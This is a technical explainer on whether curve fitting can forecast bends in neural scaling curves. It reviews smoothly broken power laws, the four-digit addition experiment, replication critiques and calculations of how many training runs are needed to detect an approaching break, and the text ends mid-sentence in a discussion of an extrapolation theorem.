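# Can curve fitting predict where a neural scaling trend will bend?

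## Scaling curves and the ways they bend

A scaling curve plots a neural network's performance, on the vertical axis, against a quantity that its builders increase, on the horizontal axis. That quantity is usually the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), the amount of training data, or the computing power used for training, called training compute. Each point is normally a separate trained network, though a curve can also follow one network through its training. Many of these curves are regular enough that researchers use them to forecast the performance of networks nobody has trained yet. Some curves bend, though, and a forecast that continues the earlier trend past the bend will be wrong.

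The best-known examples come from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), in which Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained text-predicting networks with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The networks' prediction error, or loss, fell smoothly across these ranges, by about 5% with each doubling of the parameters. The researchers saw no departure from the trend at the upper end, but noted that it would have to flatten before the loss reached zero.

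The main reason to forecast from small networks is that large ones are expensive to train. If the data grow in proportion to the parameters, compute rises with the square of the network's size. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) calculates that one run at a billion parameters then takes as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million, or 65,536 runs at 4 million. Laboratories would therefore like to test their ideas on small networks and train only the best one at full size. But *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) points out that the methods that do best at small scale are often no longer the best at larger scale, so a laboratory needs to know how each method's curve continues as well as which one is ahead today. Anthropic has a team for this, called Science of Scaling. *Turning compute into intelligence*, an Air Street Press article about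 the team's head, Ted Moskovitz, describes such experiments as a way to reduce uncertainty before the company commits compute to a large run.

Extrapolating a fitted curve can work very well when the curve does not bend. *Predict before you train* (2026), a study of networks for particle physics, fitted a scaling law to runs of at most 3 × 10^18 arithmetic operations and then trained five more networks, the largest with 113 times that compute. The law predicted all five losses to within one percent.

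### The plain power law

The formula behind most such forecasts is the power law:

y = a + b x^(−c)

Here x is the scale and y is the loss. The constant a is the floor that y approaches as x grows, b sets the height of the curve, and c sets how fast it falls. As an example, we use a = 2, b = 10 and c = 0.5, and measure x in millions of parameters.

| x | y | y − a |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 10 |
| 100 | 3 | 1 |
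| 10,000 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.01 | 0.01 |

On ordinary axes this curve falls steeply and then flattens just above 2. The last column shows that every hundredfold increase in x divides the excess over the floor by ten. Equal distances on a logarithmic axis represent equal multiplications, so when the excess is plotted against x with both axes logarithmic, each of those steps moves the point right by one fixed distance and down by another, and the points fall on a straight line. Taking logarithms of the formula gives the same result, log(y − a) = log b − c log x, which is a line with slope −c.

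Measured slopes are usually much shallower than in this example. To halve the excess, x must grow by a factor of 2^(1/c) (Zhao and Ren, 2026, *Foundations of the Scaling Law*). That factor is four when c = 0.5 and about 9,000 when c = 0.076, the value Kaplan and colleagues measured for parameters.

The line is straight only after the floor is subtracted. With the 2 left in, the example levels off on log-log axes and seems to bend, although a single power law produced every point. Nobody observes the floor directly, so it has to be estimated together with b and c. Lourie and colleagues fitted the same law to independent samples of small runs and found that the fits agreed near the data but had very different floors. A fitted floor can also hide a real change of slope. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), a plain power law with a floor of 1.042 missed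 the curvature at both ends of the data, while a formula that allowed one change of slope put the floor at 0.106.

Even with a good fit, a forecast gets less certain the further its target is from the range of scales used in the fit. Zhao and Ren show the error band widening with this distance. They calculate the band by assuming that the same power law continues, so it doesn't allow for a bend.

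### Loss and task accuracy

The shape of a scaling curve depends a good deal on what is plotted on the vertical axis. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The value of −ln p is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 0.11 when p is 0.9. Any small gain in p lowers the loss a little.

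Task accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right, behaves differently because it has hard limits. It cannot pass 100%, and on a test with four options per question, blind guessing earns about 25%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) treats a benchmark score as an S-shaped function of the gap between a model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. The score stays flat while the test is too hard, climbs in the middle, and flattens again once the test is too easy.

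Scoring can also turn steady improvement into a sharp rise. Suppose an answer counts only if all five of its tokens are right, and the model gets each one right independently with probability p. As p rises in equal steps from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the share of correct answers rises from 3% to 17% to 59%.

Loss is easier to forecast than accuracy, but accuracy is usually what people want to know, and the two are only loosely linked. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, sort the relations they found between loss and task scores into six types, only one of which is predictable improvement. In the other five, scores got worse as loss improved, changed direction, showed no trend, scattered too widely to interpret, or stayed flat and then rose sharply.

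### Kinds of bend

A break is where a scaling curve passes from one approximate power law to another with a different slope. On log-log axes, with the floor subtracted, the curve looks like two straight stretches joined by a bend. The bend can be sharp or spread over several powers of ten. If the slope in the example above changed from −0.5 to −1, a hundredfold increase in x would divide the excess by a hundred instead of ten.

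A plateau is a flat stretch of a curve, either at chance level before a rise or near a ceiling after one. A curve that leaves a plateau goes through a break, because its slope is no longer zero.

Some scaling curves reverse direction. In inverse scaling, performance on a task gets worse as models are scaled up. A contest called the Inverse Scaling Prize collected such tasks. In U-shaped scaling, performance falls with scale and then rises; inverted-U scaling is the reverse. These names describe performance, so a U-shaped task appears as a hump on a plot of error. In a related pattern, double descent, error falls, rises for a while, and then falls again as scale increases.

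One well-understood cause of bends is increasing a model's parameters without increasing its data. A common formula for language models, described in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), adds two shrinking terms to the floor, one that depends on the number of parameters and one that depends on the amount of data. When only the parameters increase, the first term shrinks until the second is nearly all that remains above the floor, and the curve levels off. A researcher who has also varied the data can calculate roughly where this will happen, but doing so from only the early part of the parameter curve is much harder, because the data term looks like part of the floor.

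### An inflection that depends on the axes

People often speak of a curve's inflection point as if it were the place where the curve bends. An inflection point is a point where the curvature changes sign, for example where a falling curve stops getting steeper and starts getting shallower. Whether there is one can depend on the axes. Take the curve

y = 1/4 + (1/2) / (1 + x²)

which is one of the examples in Caballero and colleagues, rearranged. It starts at 0.75, as an error rate might under guessing among four options, and falls towards a floor of 0.25.

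| x | y | Slope on linear axes | Slope on log-log axes, floor subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.745 | −0.10 | −0.02 |
| 0.58 | 0.625 | −0.32 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.500 | −0.25 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 0.300 | −0.03 | −1.80 |
| 10 | 0.255 | −0.001 | −1.98 |

On linear axes, the curve falls most steeply at x = 1/√3, or about 0.58, so it has an inflection point there. On log-log axes with the floor subtracted, the slope is −2x²/(1 + x²). This decreases steadily from 0 towards −2, so the curvature never changes sign and there is no inflection point. The curve still has a break centred on x = 1, where the slope is halfway between its two limits. If the floor is not subtracted, the log-log curve levels off at the right and has an inflection point at about x = 1.32.

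The same curve therefore has an inflection at 0.58, at 1.32 or nowhere, depending on how it is plotted. A claim to have predicted "the inflection point" means little unless the axes are specified. The break is a more stable target, though locating it still depends on using the right floor.

### Expressing, fitting and locating a bend

Three questions about formulas and bends are easy to run together.

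A plain power law cannot express a bend. It only ever falls or only ever rises, and Caballero and colleagues show that it has no inflection point on linear axes. Their smoothly broken power law joins several power-law segments, so it can both change direction and have inflection points. But they note that with enough segments, such a formula can fit any smooth curve of one variable. Its flexibility alone therefore gives no reason to expect one future trend over another.

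Even with data on both sides of the bend, noise and the choice of fitting procedure make the formula harder to fit. Outsiders may also struggle to check the result. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) surveyed 51 scaling-law papers, of which 28 described how they fitted their curves and 19 supplied their analysis code. Still, data beyond the bend allow researchers to measure the new slope. A good fit to these data can be very useful for forecasting further along the new segment, but it does not show that anyone could have predicted the bend.

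Before any network past the bend has been trained, the formula can locate the bend only if the earlier points favour one position for it over the others.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows why the last of these is so much harder. The paper fitted two formulas to language models' test scores as they rose during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards good answers. In the first formula, the score rises by the same amount for every tenfold increase in compute, indefinitely, while in the second it levels off towards a ceiling. Both fitted the data well, but their predictions diverged beyond the fitted range, and which one forecast better varied by run and benchmark. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the second formula's fit to one run put the ceiling at 100%, the highest value allowed, and the halfway point of the climb near the end of the data. The data did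 not establish whether there was a bend nearby, let alone where, and the paper warns against reading such fitted values as long-run limits.

Lourie, Hu and Cho say that if the function that describes one part of a curve does not hold for the rest, nobody can extrapolate from the small end to the large. That is surely right for a perfectly abrupt change, but less obviously so for a smooth one. In the table above, the log-log slope has already moved from 0 to −0.02 at a tenth of the way to the break. Whether a change like that is ever large enough to use, given ordinary noise, has to be worked out case by case.

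### What a purely extrapolative method may use

A purely extrapolative method predicts a curve's continuation only from earlier points on that same curve and an assumed formula. It may average over many seeds, the random starting states of training runs, to reduce noise. It may drop some of the early points, or hold back the largest ones to choose between formulas. The following are off limits:

- curves from other tasks, even closely related ones;
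- curves from networks trained by other methods;
- measurements taken inside the network, such as the activity of particular components.

The restriction lets us tell what the curve itself contributes. If a forecaster has watched twenty similar tasks start improving rapidly at about the same scale and predicts that the next one will too, the forecast may be excellent, but the information came from the other twenty. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) falls outside the definition for this reason. Its predictor is a neural network trained on the records of 144 training configurations, and its inputs include the probabilities that a model assigns to individual tokens. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the definition's boundary. It fits one formula to runs that differ in parameters, data, training steps and other settings at once, so a forecast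 along any one axis draws on more than a single curve.

The line between curve fitting and methods that use outside knowledge is not perfectly sharp, because the assumed formula is outside knowledge too. Researchers trust power laws because so many earlier curves followed them. The definition lets a method take the general shape from those earlier curves, but it must use the current curve's own points to estimate where that curve will bend.

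## Four-digit addition and the smoothly broken power law

The best-known formula for scaling curves that bend is the smoothly broken power law of Caballero and colleagues, who call it a broken neural scaling law (BNSL). They tested it on a large collection of published curves, then trained a tiny network to do four-digit addition to find out how much of a curve they had to fit before the formula could predict the rest.

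### The formula

For a curve with n breaks, the formula is

y = a + b x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/d₁)^(1/f₁))^(−c₁f₁) × … × (1 + (x/dₙ)^(1/fₙ))^(−cₙfₙ)

The first part, a + b x^(−c₀), is the plain power law. Each break multiplies the part above the floor a by another bracketed factor. The curve y = 1/4 + (1/2)/(1 + x²), which has an inflection point on some axes and not on others, is a BNSL with one break. Its constants are as follows.

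| Constant | What it sets | Value for this curve |
|---|---|---|
| a | The floor | 1/4 |
| b | The height of the first segment above the floor | 1/2 |
| c₀ | The steepness of the first segment | 0 |
| c₁ | The change in steepness at the break | 2 |
| d₁ | The position of the break on the x-axis | 1 |
| f₁ | The sharpness of the break (smaller is sharper) | 1/2 |

When x is far below d, (x/d)^(1/f) is close to zero, the bracket is close to 1, and the break has almost no effect. When x is far above d, the 1 inside the bracket is negligible, and the whole term is close to (x/d)^(−c). On log-log axes with the floor subtracted, the slope therefore goes from −c₀ before the first break to −(c₀ + c₁) after it, and is halfway between them at x = d. A positive c₁ makes a falling curve steeper, while a negative c₁ makes it shallower, or turns it upwards if c₀ + c₁ is negative.

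The constant f controls how gradual the bend is. The middle 80% of the change in slope happens as x grows by a factor of 81^f, which is 9 for the curve in the table. With f = 0.1, the factor would be about 1.6, so a curve could go through most of its bend between 1,000 and 1,600 training examples.

A plain power law has three constants, a, b and c₀, and each break adds three more, so a curve with one break has six. Whoever fits the curve also has to choose the number of breaks.

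Caballero and colleagues took the idea from astrophysics, where researchers use the same kind of formula for quantities such as cosmic-ray energies. Another group had mentioned a one-break version for neural networks in passing in 2021, but did not fit it to data.

### Why the older formulas cannot bend back

Caballero and colleagues compare BNSL with four older formulas, labelled M1 to M4. M1 is a power law without a floor, and M2 is the plain power law with one. M3 adds a constant that lets the curve flatten at one end. M4, which Ibrahim Alabdulmohsin and colleagues proposed in 2022, describes a curve that starts flat at the level of random guessing, falls, and levels off at a floor. M4 can already produce the curve in the table above. But all four formulas are monotonic, meaning each only falls or only rises.

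For M1, M2 and M3 this follows from the slope. On ordinary axes the slope of the plain power law is −bc₀x^(−c₀−1), which is never zero when x is positive, so it cannot change sign. The slope of M3 is never zero either. M4 needs a different argument because its formula gives the scale x as a function of the score y. Each score therefore corresponds to only one scale, whereas a curve that turned back would pass through some scores more than once.

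Double descent is the standard example of a curve that turns back, and BNSL can follow it with two breaks. Suppose the floor is zero, b = 1 and c₀ = 0.5, with very sharp breaks at x = 10 (c₁ = −1) and x = 100 (c₂ = 1). The slope is then −0.5 on the first segment, +0.5 on the second and −0.5 on the third. The error falls from 1 at x = 1 to 0.32 at x = 10, climbs back to 1 at x = 100, and falls to 0.1 by x = 10,000. It equals 0.5 at x = 4, x = 25 and x = 400, which is impossible for a monotonic formula. Caballero and colleagues fitted a two-break curve to the test loss of translation networks of increasing width, and the curve also predicted the loss of the larger networks they had held out.

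A BNSL can fit a second descent without being able to predict it from earlier data. After its last break, it follows a single power law indefinitely, so if the data stop while the error is rising, the fitted curve keeps rising. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, found this when they cut real double-descent curves short at various points. Anyone who knows about double descent would expect the error to fall again eventually, but that knowledge comes from other curves.

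*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero et al., 2026) treats reversals differently. It reports that a curve that falls and then rises always seems to follow the sum of a falling power law and a rising one. The sharpness of the turn, f, then depends only on how much the slope changes. If this holds generally, f does not have to be estimated separately at such a turn, but the turn's position still has to be estimated from the data.

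### Fitting the curve and counting its breaks

To fit the formula, Caballero and colleagues first try a coarse grid of values for all the constants and keep the best combination. A standard least-squares routine then adjusts these constants to minimize the squared difference between the logarithms of the predicted and actual values. They add 1 to each value before taking its logarithm to avoid trouble near zero. They do the grid search first because the least-squares routine improves on its starting guess in small steps, and a bad guess can lead it to a poor fit.

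"Broken Neural Scaling Laws" suggests choosing the number of breaks by setting aside the few largest-scale points available for fitting. The forecaster fits the remaining points with no break, one break, two breaks and so on, and keeps the number that best predicts the points set aside. The same test can decide whether to drop some of the points at the smallest scales. For example, if a curve has a very sharp break followed by a gentle one, a forecaster who only wants to predict what comes next can cut off the part with the sharp break and fit a single-break curve to the rest.

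This procedure can only find breaks that affect the data already collected. Adding a break well beyond the largest data point would hardly change the predictions for the points set aside, so the test would provide no reason to include it.

The number of constants is also a practical problem. Some of the curves in the paper come from GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI trained in eight sizes. Holding out the largest leaves seven points to fit a formula that has six constants when there is a single break. Seven points were enough for a few tasks, because their results varied little between training runs. Caballero and colleagues say that accurate forecasts for many other tasks would require considerably more.

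### The benchmark results

The main test used a public collection of scaling curves compiled by Alabdulmohsin and colleagues. Seventy-two of the curves show how well image classifiers do on a new task, given a few labelled examples of each category, as their original training set grows. Another 20 cover language modelling, translation and assorted language tasks. Caballero and colleagues fitted BNSL to the smaller scales and compared its errors at the larger scales with those of the older formulas. The table shows how often each formula extrapolated best.

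| Formula | Vision (72 curves) | Language (20 curves) |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | 2.78% | 10% |
| M2 (plain power law) | 4.17% | 5% |
| M3 | 9.72% | 10% |
| M4 | 13.89% | 0% |
| BNSL | 69.44% | 75% |

The margins were often large. Averaged over the 18 curves for ImageNet, a standard image-classification task, BNSL's root mean squared log error was 0.0059 and M4's was 0.0158. An error of 0.01 means predictions are typically about 1% off.

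These tests were not set up to show that the formula can predict bends. Unless the paper says otherwise, each plot covers the region around or next to a single break in the curve fitted to the smaller points, as Caballero and colleagues also noted in their slides for the 2023 conference where they presented the work. In most of these tests, then, the fitted points already gave evidence of the bend, and the formula only had to continue the curve past it.

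BNSL's failures also suggest that it needs fitted data that show the bend. Many of its worst forecasts were for Caltech101, another image-classification task. On five of the six Caltech101 curves for MLP-Mixer networks, BNSL did worse than the plain power law, with more than twice the error in the worst case. Judging by eye, Caballero and colleagues think that the largest fitted point in the unsuccessful Caltech101 cases was near or before a break, and that there were too few points for the fitting routine to distinguish a break from noise. They give the same explanation for their poor forecasts on some of the language tasks.

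Distance alone seems to be less of an obstacle. In another test, the researchers fitted BNSL to published results from the small training runs OpenAI had used to forecast the performance of GPT-4, its 2023 language model. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's score on a set of computer code, although GPT-4 used more than 100,000 times the compute of the largest fitted run. This is only one held-out point, and the curve had no new sharp break before it. Still, the formula did far better here than in the addition experiment, where it could not extrapolate across even a small multiple of the data.

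### The addition experiment

The addition task has an unusually abrupt break, with a large change in slope (c) and a small f. Caballero and colleagues describe it as one of the most extreme kinds of scaling behaviour, which other researchers had called "emergent" or a "phase transition".

Their network was a small transformer (the design behind most language models) with one layer and roughly 200,000 parameters. They kept the network the same and varied the number of addition problems in its training set from 144 to 1,008. The network processed the whole training set at every training step, and each run took less than two hours on one graphics processor.

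Runs that differ only in seed can give very different results on a task like this, so Caballero and colleagues averaged more than 1,000 runs for each point on the curve. Very few scaling studies use nearly as many. The averaged curve changes from one power law to a steeper one at around 415 training examples.

With the real data, BNSL predicted the rest of the curve accurately only when the fitted points extended to training sets of at least 720 examples, 1.7 times the position of the break. That leaves only the stretch from 720 to 1,008 to predict, and the new slope is already visible by 720.

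Even an average over 1,000 runs contains some noise, so Caballero and colleagues also tested extrapolation on noiseless data. They treated the BNSL for the addition task as the true curve, generated points lying exactly on it, and fitted the formula to these points as if they did not know the constants. Although the formula was now guaranteed to be exactly right, accurate extrapolation still required points from at least 415 examples, which is almost exactly where the break is.

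The gap between 415 and 720 comes from noise and any mismatch between the formula and the real curve. More runs could presumably narrow the gap, but slowly, because the noise in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. Halving the noise would take more than 4,000 runs per point, and a thousand runs of this tiny network already take up to 2,000 hours of processor time. For a large language model, even ten runs at full size would usually be impractical.

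The simulation's limit of 415 presumably comes from rounding. In theory, exact points from any stretch of a smooth curve like this would determine all its constants, but a sharp break changes the earlier part of the curve so little that a fitting routine working with rounded numbers presumably cannot detect the difference. A better routine might improve somewhat on 415 with perfect data, but it would not help much with real data, where the noise is far larger than the rounding. The paper gives no numerical cut-off for what counts as accurate here, so both thresholds are approximate.

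Caballero and colleagues got a similar result on a second task, sparse parity, in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*. A network receives 40 binary digits and has to learn whether the number of ones among four of them is odd or even, without knowing which four matter. Its loss does not visibly improve for the first few hundred training steps. The team trained networks of different widths for different numbers of steps, averaging each point over 100 seeds. They then fitted a version of their formula that handles several quantities at once, and it extrapolated accurately.

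A noiseless simulation again showed that the fitted points must come close to every break the forecast crosses, so this is not a case of predicting a rise from a plateau. When several quantities vary, a forecaster may have more than one way to get points close to a break, such as training a narrower network for longer, but a single curve does not offer that option.

### Testing the three implications

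Caballero and colleagues draw three implications from the addition experiment, and the evidence for them is uneven.

"Broken Neural Scaling Laws" argues that when a curve has a sharp enough break, perfect extrapolation is impossible until the fitted points reach a certain scale, however many runs the forecaster averages. The noiseless simulation directly supports this for addition, at least with the paper's fitting method. But the simulation covers only one break, so it doesn't show how sharp a break has to be. A wide break starts to change the slope much earlier, so the fitted points might not need to come as close to it.

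*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* also says that no existing method can extrapolate past a further sharp break if it lies far enough beyond the data. The addition curve is consistent with this claim: when the largest training set has 300 examples, BNSL cannot predict what happens after the break at 415. But the experiment tried only one formula with one fitting routine, while the claim covers all existing methods. The claim is plausible for purely extrapolative methods, since they all work from the same points, but the experiment provides no evidence about forecasts that use other information.

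The third implication is that points from before a sharp break are often useless for predicting what comes after it. The addition experiment doesn't really test this, because the paper reports no fit that leaves out the points below 415. Caballero and colleagues themselves give a counter-example from a different experiment, in which only one of the fitted points lies beyond the last break. A single point cannot determine a slope, so the earlier points must have helped locate the start of the new segment, and the later point then showed how steep it was.

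Lee and colleagues ran a broader test of BNSL, with and without the step that drops early points, on vision, language and double-descent curves. They used two ways of choosing the settings, giving six comparisons. Dropping points increased the average error in all six, and in the worst case the error rose from 0.038 to 0.099. Part of this increase may be because the validation test picked bad places to cut, and not all of these curves have sharp breaks. Even so, early points seem to be worth keeping more often than the third implication suggests.

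### Later refits and criticisms

Researchers still use the formula. *RoboJEPA* (2026), a study of networks that learn to predict what will happen around a robot, fitted a one-break BNSL to its scaling data alongside other formulas. But BNSL's advantage over older formulas looks less certain than the original results suggest.

Lee and colleagues obtained the BNSL code from its authors and found that it lacked the step for choosing the number of breaks. They asked for clarification, received no reply, and wrote their own version from the description in the paper. Their average errors for three of the fixed formulas were as follows.

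| Curves | M2 (plain power law) | M4 | BNSL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision (72) | 0.0823 | 0.0415 | 0.0406 |
| Language (44) | 0.0367 | 0.0249 | 0.0223 |
| Large language models, by training tokens (192) | 0.0545 | 0.0410 | 0.0998 |
| Double descent (16) | 0.1140 | 0.0910 | 0.0468 |

BNSL and M4 were nearly tied on the vision curves, which are the same 72 as in the original benchmark. The ImageNet results help explain why BNSL's lead shrank. On ImageNet, Lee and colleagues' average error for M4 was 0.0158, the same as in the original paper, so the two groups almost certainly used the same data in the same way. Their average error for BNSL was 0.0121, about twice the original 0.0059. Most of that difference probably comes from how each group chose the number of breaks and which points to keep. If so, much of BNSL's original advantage on these curves depended on choices that other researchers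 could not reproduce from the paper and its code.

The formula did worst on the 192 curves from large language models, where it had the highest error of the five fixed formulas, possibly because a formula with six or more constants can fit a break to a random wiggle and then continue in the wrong direction. On double descent, where the older formulas cannot follow the curve, BNSL was clearly the best of the five. Its flexibility therefore seems useful when the data contain a real bend but risky otherwise.

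Learned predictors have since done better than the fixed formulas on average, though they haven't solved the problem of unseen breaks. Lee and colleagues trained a network on artificial curves, and its average error was lower than BNSL's on all four groups in the table. But they left out training examples in which a steadily falling curve is about to break, because they thought almost anything could happen next and such examples would only make the predictions worse.

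*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* used a one-break BNSL for a different purpose, to convert a language model's loss into its accuracy on a task. Although BNSL was given the true future loss, it beat a simple S-shaped curve on only four of ten benchmarks. Both formulas' errors were about four times as large on unfamiliar model families.

A comparison in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* suggests that the assumptions built into a formula matter more than its flexibility. Caballero and colleagues tested their new formula against three simpler versions and proved that, with enough breaks, all four can approximate the same range of curves. The full version still gave the best extrapolations on 14 of 23 vision tasks and 8 of 9 language tasks. It has more built-in assumptions about how curves approach their limits and change direction, which rule out many continuations that would fit the early data equally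 well. However, fixing the sharpness parameter f at 1 made the formula fit part of the sparse parity data badly, so sharpness still has to be estimated at many breaks.

Work in other fields has found breaks of the same kind, again using data from both sides of each break. In *Broken neural scaling laws in materials science*, Großmann, Grunert and Runge (2026) trained networks to predict how metals respond to light. They used seven training sets, doubling in size from 2,500 materials to 160,000, and averaged the results of three random seeds for each. They compared four formulas using a statistical criterion that penalises extra constants, and a smoothly broken power law scored best. The exponent rose from 0.15–0.18 before the break to 0.38–0.42 after it, and the break fell between 27,000 and 52,000 materials, depending on the type of network.

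The break also depended on network size. The curve followed a plain power law at around a million parameters but had a break for much larger networks. A forecaster who saw only one of these curves would not have known that size mattered.

A mistake about such a break can matter a lot in a field where every training example takes a separate physics calculation. If Großmann and colleagues had stopped at 20,000 materials and extrapolated the early trend, which had an exponent of 0.17, they would have expected the loss to fall by 21% between 40,000 and 160,000 materials. With the later exponent of 0.4, it falls by 43%.

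## How much of a break shows before it arrives: a calculation

The addition experiment tested one break of one sharpness. The smoothly broken power law lets us calculate how much a break of any sharpness changes the curve before the data reach it. Measuring that change can take anywhere from a couple of training runs to more than anyone could realistically do. The numbers below are original calculations from the formula unless a source is cited.

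### The trace of a future break

Take a curve with one break, subtract the floor a, and take natural logarithms:

log(y − a) = log b − c₀ log x − c f log(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))

Caballero and colleagues give the same equation for a floor of zero. The first two terms are the straight line that the curve would follow on log-log axes if there were no break. The last term is the whole effect of the break, and its size at a given scale is the trace that the break leaves there. When x is well below d, the trace is approximately

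c f (x/d)^(1/f)

A trace of 0.01 means that the curve's height above its floor is about 1% lower than the old trend would put it.

The sharpness f has a large effect because it appears in the exponent. Halfway to the break, x/d is 1/2, so (x/d)^(1/f) is (1/2)^4 = 1/16 if f = 0.25 and (1/2)^10 = 1/1,024 if f = 0.1. For a break of size c = 1, the trace is about 0.015 in the smoother case and 0.0001 in the sharper one.

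### How many runs it takes to see the trace

Suppose that runs that differ only in their random seed have heights above the floor with a standard deviation of 1% of their average. The average of n runs then has a standard error of 1% divided by √n. Two standard errors is a common minimum for telling a real effect from noise, so the forecaster needs (0.02/trace)² runs. The table gives this number of runs for a break of size 1, with all the runs at a single scale.

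| f | Trace at d/2 | Runs needed at d/2 | Runs needed at d/4 | Runs needed at d/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 42,000 | 44 billion | 4 × 10^18 |
| 0.25 | 0.015 | 2 | 420 | 640,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 1 | 1 | 17 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

While the trace is small, doubling the distance to the break multiplies the number of runs by 2^(2/f). That factor is 16 when f = 0.5, 256 when f = 0.25 and about a million when f = 0.1.

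A sharp break becomes visible only close to where it occurs. With f = 0.1, detecting it takes four runs at 0.8d, 52 at 0.7d and about 1,100 at 0.6d. Each point of the addition curve is based on about a thousand runs, which with 1% noise would be enough to detect a break this sharp from about 0.6d. Detecting it from 0.5d would take nearly 40 times as many.

The smoother breaks in the table are easier to see partly because they have already begun. By d/2, a fifth of the change in slope has happened when f = 0.5, but only a thousandth when f = 0.1.

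The 1% noise figure is reasonable for language-model loss, though a little high. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) trained a 50-million-parameter model with five different seeds and found a standard deviation of 0.0027 in the loss. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found 0.0082 for a 300-million-parameter model trained on far less data. If the loss is one unit above its floor, these figures correspond to noise of 0.27% and 0.82%. Using 0.27% reduces the number of runs from 42,000 to about 3,100.

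More runs reduce only the errors that vary from run to run. A poorly chosen learning rate, for example, can raise the loss of every run at one scale, and averaging over more seeds won't remove that error. Small models are especially prone to this. When Lourie and colleagues tried random training settings, 7.9% came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. If tuning quality varies with scale, that alone can easily bend a curve by more than 0.0001.

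### Why this is the best case

The calculation so far assumes that the forecaster knows the rest of the curve exactly and only has to notice that one point is slightly below it. In practice, the forecaster also has to estimate the floor, the height and the slope from the same data, and a small error in any of these can hide the trace of the break.

Suppose the forecaster has measurements at four scales, d/16, d/8, d/4 and d/2, with the same number of runs at each. Almost all of the trace is in the last point. Lourie and colleagues give a formula for how much each measurement affects a fitted straight line, and the points at the ends affect it most. With four evenly spaced points, if the last one shifts, the line at that point moves by 70% of the shift. Most of the trace therefore goes into the fitted slope and looks like a slightly steeper trend.

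An unknown floor makes a break even harder to detect in advance. If the forecaster sets the floor too high, the curve appears to steepen towards the right on log-log axes, much as it would before a real break. Setting the floor too low can hide a real break. The table shows the effect for a curve whose first slope is −0.5.

| What the forecaster has to estimate | Runs needed, f = 0.1 | Runs needed, f = 0.25 |
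|---|---|---|
| Only the trace | 42,000 at d/2 | 2 at d/2 |
| The trace, height and slope | 140,000 at each scale | 7 at each scale |
| The trace, height, slope and floor | 1.2 million at each scale | 81 at each scale |

Measurements at more scales would help, but a laboratory probably wouldn't have even the seven runs per scale at the sizes it cares about. These figures also apply only to a forecaster who knows what shape of trace to look for, and that shape depends on f.

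Zhao and Ren note that uncertainty about the floor is tied to uncertainty about the height and slope. They recommend checking the fit's errors for a trend, which can reveal a changing slope, before committing a larger budget. This check is sensible, but it can only find a break that still shows in the errors after fitting.

### A near break and a larger, farther one

Seeing that a break is coming is much easier than working out where it is. At scales well below d, the trace can be rewritten as

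(c f d^(−1/f)) × x^(1/f)

The rate at which the trace grows with x gives f. But c and d appear only inside the bracket, so the early points determine a single number that combines them. A small break nearby and a large one farther away can leave almost the same trace.

For example, let f = 0.5 and compare a break of size 1 at d with a break of size 4 at 2d, which has the same product. The table shows the curve's height in each case as a fraction of the height the old trend predicts.

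| x | Size 1, break at d | Size 4, break at 2d |
|---|---|---|
| d/4 | 0.970 | 0.969 |
| d/2 | 0.894 | 0.886 |
| d | 0.707 | 0.640 |
| 2d | 0.447 | 0.250 |
| 4d | 0.243 | 0.040 |

The curves agree to within about 1% up to d/2, but at 4d one is six times as high as the other. A forecaster whose data stop at d/2 can be quite sure that the curve is steepening but have little idea how far it will fall.

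The forecaster can distinguish c from d only through the next term in the expansion of the trace, which is about −½ c f (x/d)^(2/f). For a break of size c = 1, measured at x = d/2, this term has a magnitude of 0.0005 when f = 0.25 and 0.00000005 when f = 0.1. Detecting it at two standard errors takes about 1,700 runs in the first case and 176 billion in the second, even if the forecaster knows everything else about the curve.

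With f = 0.5 the term is larger, but adjusting other constants can produce nearly the same effect. Suppose again that the forecaster has data at d/16, d/8, d/4 and d/2, knows f and the floor, and has to fit the height, the first slope and the size of the break. One run at each scale is enough to show that there is a break, but telling whether it is at d or 2d takes about 1,100 runs at each scale. If the floor is unknown too, no number of runs at these four scales can distinguish the two positions, because four adjustable constants can fit the four points exactly with the break at either one.

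Because of this trade-off, a good fit is weak evidence of where a break lies. A fitting routine will still return a single best value of d, which may look precise if nobody checks how well other values fit.

### Extrapolating without a formula

Demanet and Townsend (2016), in *Stable Extrapolation of Analytic Functions*, proved a limit on how accurately any method can extrapolate from the early points if the method assumes only a certain kind of smoothness. Their functions are analytic, which means that a convergent power series describes the function around each point. Such a function extends to complex numbers and stays analytic until it reaches a singularity, a point where it blows up or otherwise breaks down.

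The theorem measures smoothness by the distance to the nearest singularity. Rescale the horizontal axis so that the fitting window runs from −1 to 1, and draw an ellipse in the complex plane with its foci at these two points, just large enough to reach the nearest singularity. Let ρ be the sum of the lengths of its two semi-axes. Suppose the function never exceeds a size Q inside the ellipse, and that the forecaster has plenty of evenly spaced measurements, each wrong by at most ε. The smallest error that any method can guarantee at a point x beyond the window is then roughly

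Q × (ε/Q)^α(x), where α(x) = 1 − log(x + √(x² − 1)) / log ρ

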